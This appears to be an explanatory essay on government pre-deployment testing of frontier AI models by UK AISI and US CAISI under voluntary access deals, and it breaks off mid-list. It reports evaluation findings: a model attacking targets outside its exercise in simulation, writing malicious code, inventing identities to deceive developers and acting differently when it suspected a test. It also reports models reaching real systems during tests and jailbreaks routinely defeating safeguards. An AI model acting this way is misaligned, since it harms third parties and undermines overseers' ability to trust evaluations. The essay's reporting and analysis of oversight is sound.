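# Government AI safety research that depends on companies' voluntary access to their models

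## How governments come to test commercial AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models, and most keep the trained parameters on their own servers and sell access to the outputs. (The exceptions are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.) A government that wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a power grid or make a pathogen therefore has to examine a company's product, often before anyone outside the company has used it.

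Two public bodies do the best-known work of this kind. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Department of Commerce that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

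Both bodies rely mostly on voluntary access, which no law requires developers to give. They particularly want pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders test a model before its developer releases it, because the findings can still change the release.

Governments test commercial AI models because they otherwise know far less about them than the companies do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an information deficit and notes that other industries have addressed it by law. Aviation regulators may inspect new aircraft technology, for example, and financial regulators see new products early. The deficit has already affected AI legislation. The paper notes that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address general-purpose models.

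AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, gives the institute's reasons for testing companies' models. Outside tests check companies' claims about their products and give ministers enough warning of new abilities to prepare for them. A state tester can also use secret intelligence about real threats to design its tests, which a company cannot easily do. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, agrees that outside assessment may help most in specialised or classified areas, where companies can lack the data or expertise. AISI did not offer its tests as a safety certificate because it thought the science was too young.

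### From the offer to the published result

A pre-deployment test starts when a developer offers a model. The developer chooses which model to offer, when to offer it, and who tests it. Because access is voluntary, the developer, or a government with power over the developer, can end it at any time. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model.

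Selective disclosure, which means showing testers some models, versions or facts and not others, can distort results even if every test is perfect. Suppose developers build ten models in a year, and three have a dangerous flaw. If they submit the seven sound models and one flawed one, testers will find the flaw in one model out of eight, a rate of 12.5%, while the true rate is 30%.

That result assumes that the tests catch the flaw whenever it is there and raise no false alarms, that the developers know or suspect which models have it, and that the testers take the eight models for a fair sample. If the developers instead held back two models at random, the testers would on average still see 30%. Testers who know that two models are missing can say that the true rate lies between 10% and 30%, but testers who do not know how many models exist can set no such bounds. A company can also withhold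 a troublesome model without acting in bad faith, because it may spend its last weeks before a launch fixing the model and have no time left to show it to anyone.

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and often add separate filters that block dangerous answers. If a model with these safeguards doesn't write malware when asked, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the safeguards stopped it. AISI therefore asks for a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, to measure what the model can do, and for the version the public will get, to check whether the safeguards hold. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples.

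The developer decides how much access to give. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that by default it gives outside testers the models it intends to release to the public. It provides helpful-only models or unpublished information when it judges that an evaluation needs them. The Decoder reported that CAISI also receives versions with weaker guardrails.

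AISI also asks companies for background information. It wants to talk with a company's specialists before and during a test about which methods bring out a model's abilities and what safeguards the company plans, and to see internal test results so that it can calibrate its own. A missing item can limit what a tester can conclude. Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on September 3, 2026, and measured how often the model expressed a suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo compared it with the older GPT-5.5 rather than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests, abilities and risks, describes this comparison.

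Then there is time. AISI described three tiers of testing in 2024:

- automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report;
- tests with some manual work and expert probing, which take one to two weeks;
- full expert attacks on the model, sometimes with trials on human volunteers, which can take several weeks.

A concerning result in one tier triggers the next, so a short window can end just as the results become interesting.

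In a second invented example, a model has a flaw that testers have a 10% chance of finding on each day of testing. The chance of missing it for five days is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so testers with five days find it 41% of the time. With twenty days, the chance of missing it falls to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and they find it 88% of the time. The example assumes that the daily chance stays the same and that one day's result doesn't affect the next. In real testing, the daily chance changes. Automated tests find the easy flaws on the first day, which makes later days less productive, but people also get better at attacking a model after a week of working with it.

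A longer testing window also makes a clean result stronger evidence that the model has no flaw. Suppose the same testers thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance of a flaw. If they find nothing in five days, Bayes' rule lowers that figure only to 20%. If they find nothing in twenty days, it falls to 5%.

Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, including two with fast access to a version with readable reasoning. It found little misbehaviour but warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, in part because the testing period was short. Also, 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, included statements that it was being tested, and a model may behave differently when it identifies a situation as a possible test.

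To save time, AISI's staff design the tests, decide how to score them and draft the report before the model arrives, a practice AISI likens to the preregistration of scientific studies. AISI has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier "proxy" version that resembles the final model, though nobody has settled how similar the two must be.

The government body has the most freedom in designing the tests themselves. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI wrote a new test that set the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident, to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. The model did so in 60 of 499 runs. In these simulated attacks, it wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to deceive the projects' developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the number fell to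 2 in 500. AISI cautioned that the model often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and that the result would be much weaker evidence of its real-world conduct if it attacked only when it rightly thought so. In a separate test, AISI found no case of the model sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

OpenAI printed AISI's key findings and caveats in the system card on the day of release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary published the same day and probably read by far more people, left them out and said that Astra was better than its predecessor at "staying within its authorized scope". On September 28, 25 days after the release, AISI published its own account, which reported that Astra carried out such unsanctioned attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models, a comparison that was missing from the findings in the system card.

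The two claims can both be true, because OpenAI's came from its own evaluations and AISI's came from a test designed to elicit misbehavior. The order of events doesn't show that OpenAI delayed anything, since AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out. But for more than three weeks, readers could find AISI's findings only in OpenAI's card.

A tester's agreement with the company determines what it may publish. OpenAI has released excerpts from its contracts with private testers. One excerpt allows them to publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI has reviewed it and approved it in writing, and treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Another lifts the confidentiality for results from a version that OpenAI has released publicly. Under such terms, a tester who finds something alarming in an early version that the company then fixes or shelves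 needs the company's consent to tell anyone. OpenAI lists its work with AISI and CAISI separately, so its agreements with the two governments may have different terms.

All of this affects how independent the findings are. A finding is independent to the extent that it would have come out the same, and reached the public in the same form, whatever the developer wanted. Independence varies from step to step. AISI designed its Astra test independently but depended on OpenAI for access to the model it tested.

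Testers who depend on a company for access to its next model also have a reason to avoid displeasing it. This can lead to capture, in which a public body drifts, intentionally or not, towards serving the industry it examines. Capture need not involve false results. Testers might choose tests less likely to embarrass the company, or delay publishing unwelcome findings. AISI has described the outside tester both as an independent check on companies' claims and as a "constructive partner" to them, and those roles can conflict when the findings are unfavourable.

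### The case for voluntary access

The clearest advantage of voluntary access is speed. AISI reported in February 2024, about three months after its founding, that it had begun pre-deployment testing. Few parliaments pass a technical law that quickly. The drafting history of the EU's AI Act also suggests that a law written early might have covered the wrong systems. A voluntary agreement is also easier to amend than a law when the models change.

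Cooperation also brings technical help. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (September 2025), AISI credits Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it in-depth access, including tools and details of safeguards that they had not made public. A court could order a company to hand over a model, but it would have more trouble making the company's engineers volunteer which prompting method works best or which weakness worries them. Companies are more likely to share this kind of information with people they trust to keep it confidential and to report problems to the company first.

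Developers also supply things they would not otherwise make for outsiders, such as a helpful-only model. This takes separate training, and the company has to secure, support and later withdraw the model. Where no law requires such a version, testers can get one only if the company chooses to provide it.

The companies get something in return. When Microsoft agreed to give CAISI and AISI its models, it said that testing helps it stay ahead of AI-driven cyberattacks, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Governments can also offer classified knowledge, free expert labour and some public credibility. These are part of a government's leverage, meaning whatever it can offer or withhold to make a developer grant access. The arrangement is stable as long as the company finds the exchange worthwhile.

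The argument from trust is weaker than it looks as a case against legal powers. The aviation inspectors Kolt and colleagues mention have legal authority, and manufacturers still have to work with them every day. Kolt and colleagues also list four things a government body needs to receive safety information: information security, technical competence, the capacity and legal authority to act, and independence. Voluntary access can help with competence, because the testers learn on the best models, but it provides no legal authority and somewhat weakens independence.

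### Why developers limit access

Developers have reasons for caution besides hiding bad news. In their RUSI paper, Hurel and colleagues detail the security reasons, drawing on 39 experts from companies, testing organisations, government and civil society, many of whom met in three workshops in late 2025. They divide access into three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and often the ability to fine-tune the model. White-box access covers everything, including the parameters and the training data.

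The paper sets seven risks against these levels. An outsider could steal the model, reconstruct the methods behind it, tamper with it, or learn to bypass its safeguards. Someone could expose sensitive material by accident. Someone could also steal a tester's login, or an account could stay open after the test ends.

Even black-box access carries some risk, because an attacker can send huge numbers of prompts and train a copy of the model on the answers. The authors rate this risk of theft as medium, rising to high if the tester can also read the model's internals. They consider permission to change the model the most dangerous, with high ratings for tampering and for evading safeguards. That permission includes fine-tuning and altering safety controls, which are close to what AISI says it needs for a good test.

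The danger is real. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Still, the paper's ratings are expert judgements that the authors call indicative, and they concede that some of the threats are theoretical. Most of their real-world examples come from ordinary commercial breaches and misuse that involved no outside tester. Google supported the project. The paper covers only private evaluators and independent researchers, so its ratings apply to AISI and CAISI by analogy at best. AISI has its systems attacked on purpose to find weak points, limits each project to named staff, and uses code names for companies and tests.

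Hurel and colleagues would still allow outside access, but under shared standards instead of decisions that "remain ad hoc". They propose vetting staff, making logins expire automatically, and using workspaces from which nobody can export the model. Two of their other controls directly affect government testers. One is the ability to cut off access promptly, which is sound security but also makes access revocable. The other is logging and reviewing what testers do. AISI wants guarantees against logging, because a developer that records the prompts learns the test and could prepare its next model for it. OpenAI says it offers private testers zero data retention where they need it, so companies can accept limits on logging. But the security case for logging conflicts with AISI's case against it, and no common rule settles which should take priority.

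In summer 2026 the tests themselves became a reason for caution. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries and reached real systems on the internet during cyber evaluations at two outside testers, AISI and the private firm Irregular. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and disabled OpenAI's cyber filters to see what the models could do under conditions closer to a real attack. OpenAI said it would keep working with both organisations, but would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

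## Britain's first access agreements, 2023 to 2024

In *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced on June 12 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The access was for a government taskforce, which became AISI five months later.

The phrase "early or priority access" left the companies a lot of room for interpretation. Sharing a model weeks before launch would count as early access, but a company could arguably give priority access by putting the government first in the queue on launch day, which would leave no time for pre-deployment testing. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what type of data the companies had pledged to share.

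### The Bletchley text and the announcements

Sunak hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from the summit, lists ten developers among the participants, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. In it, governments and companies "recognised the importance of" working together to test the next generation of models, and acknowledged that tests for harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed".

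That is the closest the text comes to a pledge. It gives developers the responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing" themselves. No company commits to giving any government a model, and the word "access" does not appear. The text also does not cover how long a test should last or what should happen if testers find something dangerous.

In the statement, governments also recognised their growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with other governments "as appropriate". They planned to share results with countries where the model would be available, and remained responsible for protecting their own citizens from critical national security risks. Most of the leading developers were American, so the statement, read literally, gave the US government the main role in testing their models. Britain's clearest claim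 was over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak described the outcome in firmer terms. He announced a "landmark agreement" to test new models together "before they are released", and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. In the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said he was excited to see AISI launch and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither mentioned handing over a model.

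Six days later Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, gave MPs a more specific version. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said nine developers had agreed to work with governments to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them in 2024. The Labour MP Dawn Butler asked whether the developers had promised full access. Clifford replied that they had agreed to access "consistent with pre-deployment testing" and referred her to the chair's statement, which contains no such undertaking. He believed the companies had acted in good faith but conceded that they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

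The announcements went further than the written text on the point that mattered most to AISI. The text states the principle that testing should happen before release, while Sunak and Clifford announced that companies had committed to letting governments do some of it. The companies may have said more in person than they put in writing, and Clifford, who helped to run the summit, plainly thought there was an agreement.

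Any detailed terms would be in separate access agreements, which officials were still negotiating with the three companies from June. Clifford called them "hugely complex" because of the commercial secrets, intellectual property and security involved. He said AISI was not asking for the models' weights (their trained parameters), since officials thought they needed only the form of access that the public would have. He also said the companies would not use AISI's test prompts in future versions of their models.

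Clifford also gave MPs a reason to doubt that companies' goodwill would be enough. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months when it had no serious rival in chatbots. Clifford expected "very large" commercial pressure to release GPT-4's successor early, because each month of testing keeps a product from customers.

### What Politico found in April 2024

Politico reported in April 2024 that AISI had not received most of the expected access. According to a summary of the story in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, only Google DeepMind had given AISI access before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the Center described as the most powerful language model then available to the public, without giving AISI a chance to test it first.

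Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that the company was American and should only have to comply with American regulations. Other people at the companies mentioned the risk of leaking trade secrets and slowing releases.

Meta's argument is more consistent with the Bletchley text than with Sunak's account of it, because the text tied a government's testing role to models developed in its own country. But the text also called for governments to collaborate, and by then Britain and the United States had agreed to work together on testing.

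Whether the companies broke a promise depends on which promise is meant. Readers argued about this under an online copy of the newsletter. One suspected that Politico had misreported the story, because no good source for the commitment had surfaced. Another replied that the companies would have told Politico if there had been no agreement, and that their quoted answers did not dispute it. The newsletter's author then rewrote its opening to describe the evidence more clearly.

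Accounts also differ on which companies made commitments. Sunak named three in June 2023. *Safety first?* (2024), a critique of AISI by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having committed to pre-release access before the summit. Politico listed Meta instead of Microsoft. On this evidence, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta fell short of what Sunak had announced at Bletchley but did not breach the published statement. The case against Meta is the weakest because Sunak did not name it in June.

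The Center's summary includes no reply from the government, and ministers disclosed little elsewhere. On April 17 Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the science committee, who was not responding to Politico, asked in the Commons whether AISI had received the models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had made the changes it requested. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, replied that AISI was testing models before and after deployment, but she declined to name them, saying the information was "highly commercially sensitive" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024).

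A month later the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* described "real engagement" from the leading companies on pre-deployment testing. It mentioned only one frontier model that the institute had tested before deployment, which is compatible with Politico's finding that one company had cooperated.

In a report that May, Clark's committee asked the government to say which models AISI had been unable to access, name any developer that had refused access and give the developer's reasons, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The magazine asked the technology department whether AISI had tested all the models that companies had agreed to provide, but got no response.

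The next government was also reticent. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### AISI's first published evaluation

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first test results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, in May 2024, just before the next AI summit, in Seoul. The paper covers five large language models that the public could already use. AISI called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and disclosed only that "major labs" had released them.

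| Area | What AISI gave the models | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 83 hacking puzzles for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 unpublished ones | The best models solved more than half of the high-school puzzles but struggled with the university ones |
| Chemistry and biology | More than 600 unpublished questions, which human experts also answered | Most models did about as well as the experts |
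| Agents | Software tasks that would take an expert under an hour, and others that could take more than four | Two models completed 20% to 40% of the short tasks, and no model completed a long one |
| Safeguards | Harmful questions, first asked plainly and then with simple attacks | Under attack, every model complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question |

In the cyber puzzles, the model had to find a hidden string of text, so a computer could score the answers. AISI wrote ten puzzles of its own because the public ones might have been in the models' training data. The models did about as well on the new puzzles, which makes it unlikely that they had simply memorised solutions. The university-level result is less precise because there were only 12 puzzles, so one more success raises a model's score by about eight percentage points.

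The human experts in the science test had web access and up to an hour for each question. AISI used another AI model to grade most of the machine answers. When checked against human graders, the grading model marked wrong answers as correct less than 1% of the time but was much less reliable on partly correct ones. Its agreement with the human graders was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The human graders' agreement with one another was 0.8.

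The attacks on safeguards could be as basic as pasting the question into a prepared prompt, and they did not noticeably reduce the quality of the models' answers. Allowing five attempts makes the safeguards look weaker than allowing only one. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, at least one of the five would succeed in 97% of cases (1 − 0.5⁵). But the measure is reasonable, because a real attacker can also try again.

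Readers could learn from this roughly what the leading models of early 2024 could do, how AISI measured it, and that basic tricks defeated the safeguards of every model in that test. They could also use the colour labels to compare a model's results across tests. For example, the model labelled Green complied with up to 28% of AISI's own harmful questions without any attack, and completed fewer than 10% of the short software tasks.

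Outsiders could not learn which company made the model labelled Green. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that AISI declined to say which companies' models it had tested. AISI did give each developer the detailed findings on its own model. But a hospital choosing a chatbot could not know to avoid the one that most readily answered harmful questions. That model's developer faced no public pressure to fix it, and outsiders could not check later whether it had. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) also pointed out that outsiders did not know whether AISI had tested the latest versions.

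Naming the tested models can show attackers which one is weakest before its developer has fixed it, and a company that expects embarrassment may not share its next model. The security risk was a weak reason for anonymity here, because basic attacks worked on every model in the safeguards test. The risk of losing future access was a stronger reason, because three of the four leading companies had reportedly given no access before release at the time.

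The evaluation also could not settle the dispute over early access, because all five models were already on the market. The attacks on safeguards used only the ordinary interface that developers sell to customers, so an outside laboratory with the same expertise and unpublished questions could have done much of the work without a special agreement.

The capability results are now out of date. AISI later reported that frontier models had far surpassed PhD-level expertise in biology and that their performance in chemistry was catching up fast. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described large improvements in safeguards, but AISI could still get around those of every system it had tested.

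### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its critique on May 17, 2024, a few days before AISI's results came out. Its staff had spoken to dozens of people who work on AI evaluations and on safety in fields such as medicines. They argued that even when companies granted AISI access, it was too shallow. Testers usually had only black-box access through an interface and could not examine the training data. A company could also show AISI one version of a model and sell another, which the institute called a "bait-and-switch".

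The institute's main complaint was that AISI had no power to make a company provide a model, to delay a model's release or to impose conditions. The institute wanted Parliament to grant powers to demand models, training data and documentation, and to block products that appeared too unsafe. It concluded that testing "is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

By 2025, AISI had access to more than the interface of some models. When it tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent that year, it had helpful-only versions and could read the reasoning of the system that monitored for unsafe use, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed its products and retrained its filters in response. The firm credits some of this success to the depth of access. That supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's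 view that shallow access limits what testers can find, but it also shows that a company may grant deeper access without a law requiring it.

The firm did not mention training data in its account of what AISI received. Testers can measure whether a model knows how to make a toxin without this data. But the data could show them which unexpected abilities to look for, and whether a model had seen the test questions before. AISI had to write its own puzzles in 2024 partly because it could not rule out that models had seen existing ones.

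At the end of 2025 AISI still had no right to demand a model, so the criticism about legal power still held, although the institute had tested more models. It tested 16 in its first year, including one from OpenAI, as Frank Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. Officials said companies came forward because the institute was "world leading", but they also thought legislation would make it easier to work with more companies. The 16 include models already on sale, and it is unclear from the figure how many models developers released without showing them to AISI first.

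Testing can be useful even without a power to block releases. OpenAI's repairs were useful, and AISI went on to test named models before release with its American counterpart. But the repairs don't show how a company would respond to a finding that put a profitable launch at risk, which is when a power to block would matter most.

### The binding rules that did not arrive

The Conservative government cited the voluntary agreement as part of its case against an early law. The science committee had recommended a narrow AI bill, and in December 2023 it asked Donelan whether one was coming. According to the UK Parliament's record, Donelan said there would be none in that session and pointed to the government's spending on AI safety and its "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing". Politico's report four months later weakened that argument.

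The government had already shifted a little in February 2024, when it said it would consider binding requirements for developers of the most powerful systems and accepted that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced ones, Computer Weekly reported. It set no date for introducing requirements. In May the committee urged the next government to be ready to legislate and to specify what would trigger a law.

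On the last day of the Bletchley summit, Labour pledged to require companies to submit new models for independent safety tests before release, according to UKTN (2023), a technology news site. Its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, which Labour won, was less specific. It promised binding requirements for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models.

The pledge of mandatory testing had linked giving AISI a permanent basis in law with requiring companies to give it their models, but the new government soon separated the two. In November 2024 a minister told senior lawmakers that testing could remain voluntary even though the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, as Hersey (2024) reported in *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*. Such a law would prevent a minister from simply deciding to abolish AISI, but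 it would give AISI no new power over OpenAI.

In a written answer on January 15, 2025, the government repeated that it intended to introduce binding requirements and make AISI permanent (UK Parliament, 2025). Later that year a Labour source told the Guardian that the bill was "properly in the background", according to Computing's *IT Essentials*. Computing also noted that Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February, and that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had often met large technology companies. Neither fact proves that Washington or the companies delayed the bill.

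Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records two ministers' replies to questions about mandatory pre-deployment testing. In July 2025, Feryal Clark told an MP that the government still "will bring forward AI legislation", but it had introduced no bill by the end of the year. In October, another MP asked the government to assess how mandatory testing would affect risks to the public. Clark's successor, Kanishka Narayan, replied that AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers".

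## The American testing agreements, 2024 to 2026

The Bletchley statement had in effect left testing American models mainly to the US government. The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, on August 29, 2024. Each company had its own agreement. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

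NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for giving the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

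NIST did not announce how long before a release the institute would get a model, whether it could ask for a version without safeguards, or what it could publish. NIST also did not say how either side could end the agreement or which models counted as "major". If a company called a new version a minor update and released it untested, outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept to its agreement.

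### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Within four months the US institute and AISI had tested two models before release and published reports on both. Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024, and OpenAI released o1 on December 5. The reports named the models, whereas AISI's results from that May had identified models only by colour.

The two institutes ran separate tests and helped each other with methods and interpretation. They said only that they had access for "a limited period". In that time, staff tried the tests on a set of practice tasks, fixed faults in the prompts and software, ran the full set and wrote up the results. With o1 they found further faults after the full run and had to repeat it.

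In many of the tests the model worked as an agent. It proposed a command, the testers' software ran it on a virtual computer and returned the output, and the cycle repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of steps. The table gives the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, except for o1's British cyber score, which comes from the technical report. Brackets show the best score by an older or rival model in the same test.

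| Test | Tester | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| "Apprentice"-level tasks from a set of 47 hacking challenges | UK | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human improvement | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

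Some of these gaps are small. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 hacking challenges, and the best comparison model solved 14. The testers calculated their margins of error from the spread of scores across tasks, and with 40 tasks, Sonnet's score of 32.5% has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

The o1 result on the same challenges is more informative. The model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and solved 45% of the challenges at least once. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 35%, against 30% for the best comparison model. It solved every challenge that any of the comparison models solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. The testers found that o1 had clearly added something new only in cryptography, and was otherwise roughly level with the models already on sale.

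Scores are hard to compare between reports. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% on the machine-learning tasks in its own report. It was later listed as a comparison model for o1, but the best comparison score in that test was 49%. Either the testers left Sonnet out of that comparison or its score dropped by at least eight points between two tests a few weeks apart.

In biology, the US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, Sonnet did significantly worse than PhD-level experts in every area tested except reading tables from research papers. When given bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The o1 model did about as well as the best comparison models and also improved with tools. AISI did not publish its own biology findings for either model.

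The institutes published safeguard tests only for Sonnet. The US institute tried publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and the jailbreaks worked in most cases. AISI used both public and private jailbreaks and "routinely" got past the safeguards.

In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI (the American institute) and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to take the findings as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate for release. They expected ordinary users, who have more time, to find better ways of using the model and getting round its safeguards. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would cost, so a user with a bigger budget might get more out of the model. The comparisons between models were even less reliable, because the testers had tuned their software mainly for the two Sonnet versions.

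The o1 testers also had a different version from the one planned for release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that their version lacked some safeguards planned for the public release and had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers built workarounds, said that a better-tuned version might score higher, and made no claims about other versions. This was an innocent example of the gap between tested and sold models that the Ada Lovelace Institute had complained about.

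Both companies received initial findings before they released their models. The public got the results 28 days after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's. OpenAI mentioned in the o1 system card that the two institutes had tested a version of the model but left out their findings.

Publishing at this level of detail lets outsiders catch mistakes. For example, NIST's summary gives o1 a score of 36% on AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, ten points behind the best comparison model, but the technical report gives 46%, which ties it with that model.

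### From safety institute to CAISI

The Trump administration announced a new name and emphasis for the institute on June 3, 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the future CAISI as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", as CIO Dive reported.

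The practical changes were smaller than the language suggests. CAISI stayed inside NIST and became industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research, according to a NIST presentation (2025). Testing remained voluntary. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The 2024 tests had already covered hacking and biology, but the attention to foreign models was new, and CAISI later published studies of Chinese ones.

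The word "demonstrable" could still narrow the research. A model's tendency to hide its intentions from testers is much harder to demonstrate than its ability to write malware, so a body told to study demonstrable risks has a weaker mandate to look for that tendency. CAISI's double role also creates a risk of capture by the companies, because it looks for faults in their products while serving as their main contact in government.

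The administration also renegotiated the existing agreements. NIST disclosed this only in May 2026, when it said the earlier partnerships now reflected the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan. The White House published that plan in July 2025, so the renegotiation probably happened between then and May 2026. NIST did not give a date or list the terms that changed. The only partnerships it had announced in 2024 were with OpenAI and Anthropic.

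### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the expansion a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

The announcement is more specific than the one from 2024. CAISI tests models before and after release and does other research on them. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from across the government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers can draw on secret intelligence.

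This largely addresses the old complaint about shallow access. But "frequently" allows exceptions, and NIST did not announce how many days of testing the companies had agreed to or who could publish the results. Later that month the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the three agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

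On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. A full 30 days would be generous. If testers had a 10% chance of finding a flaw each day, as in the invented example in the first section, they would find it 96% of the time over that period. But the order sets no minimum, and compliance is voluntary.

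### What the public can read

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that their developers had still not released. NIST did not list them, so nobody outside can work out exactly what share is public. At least four reports are available:

- the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet;
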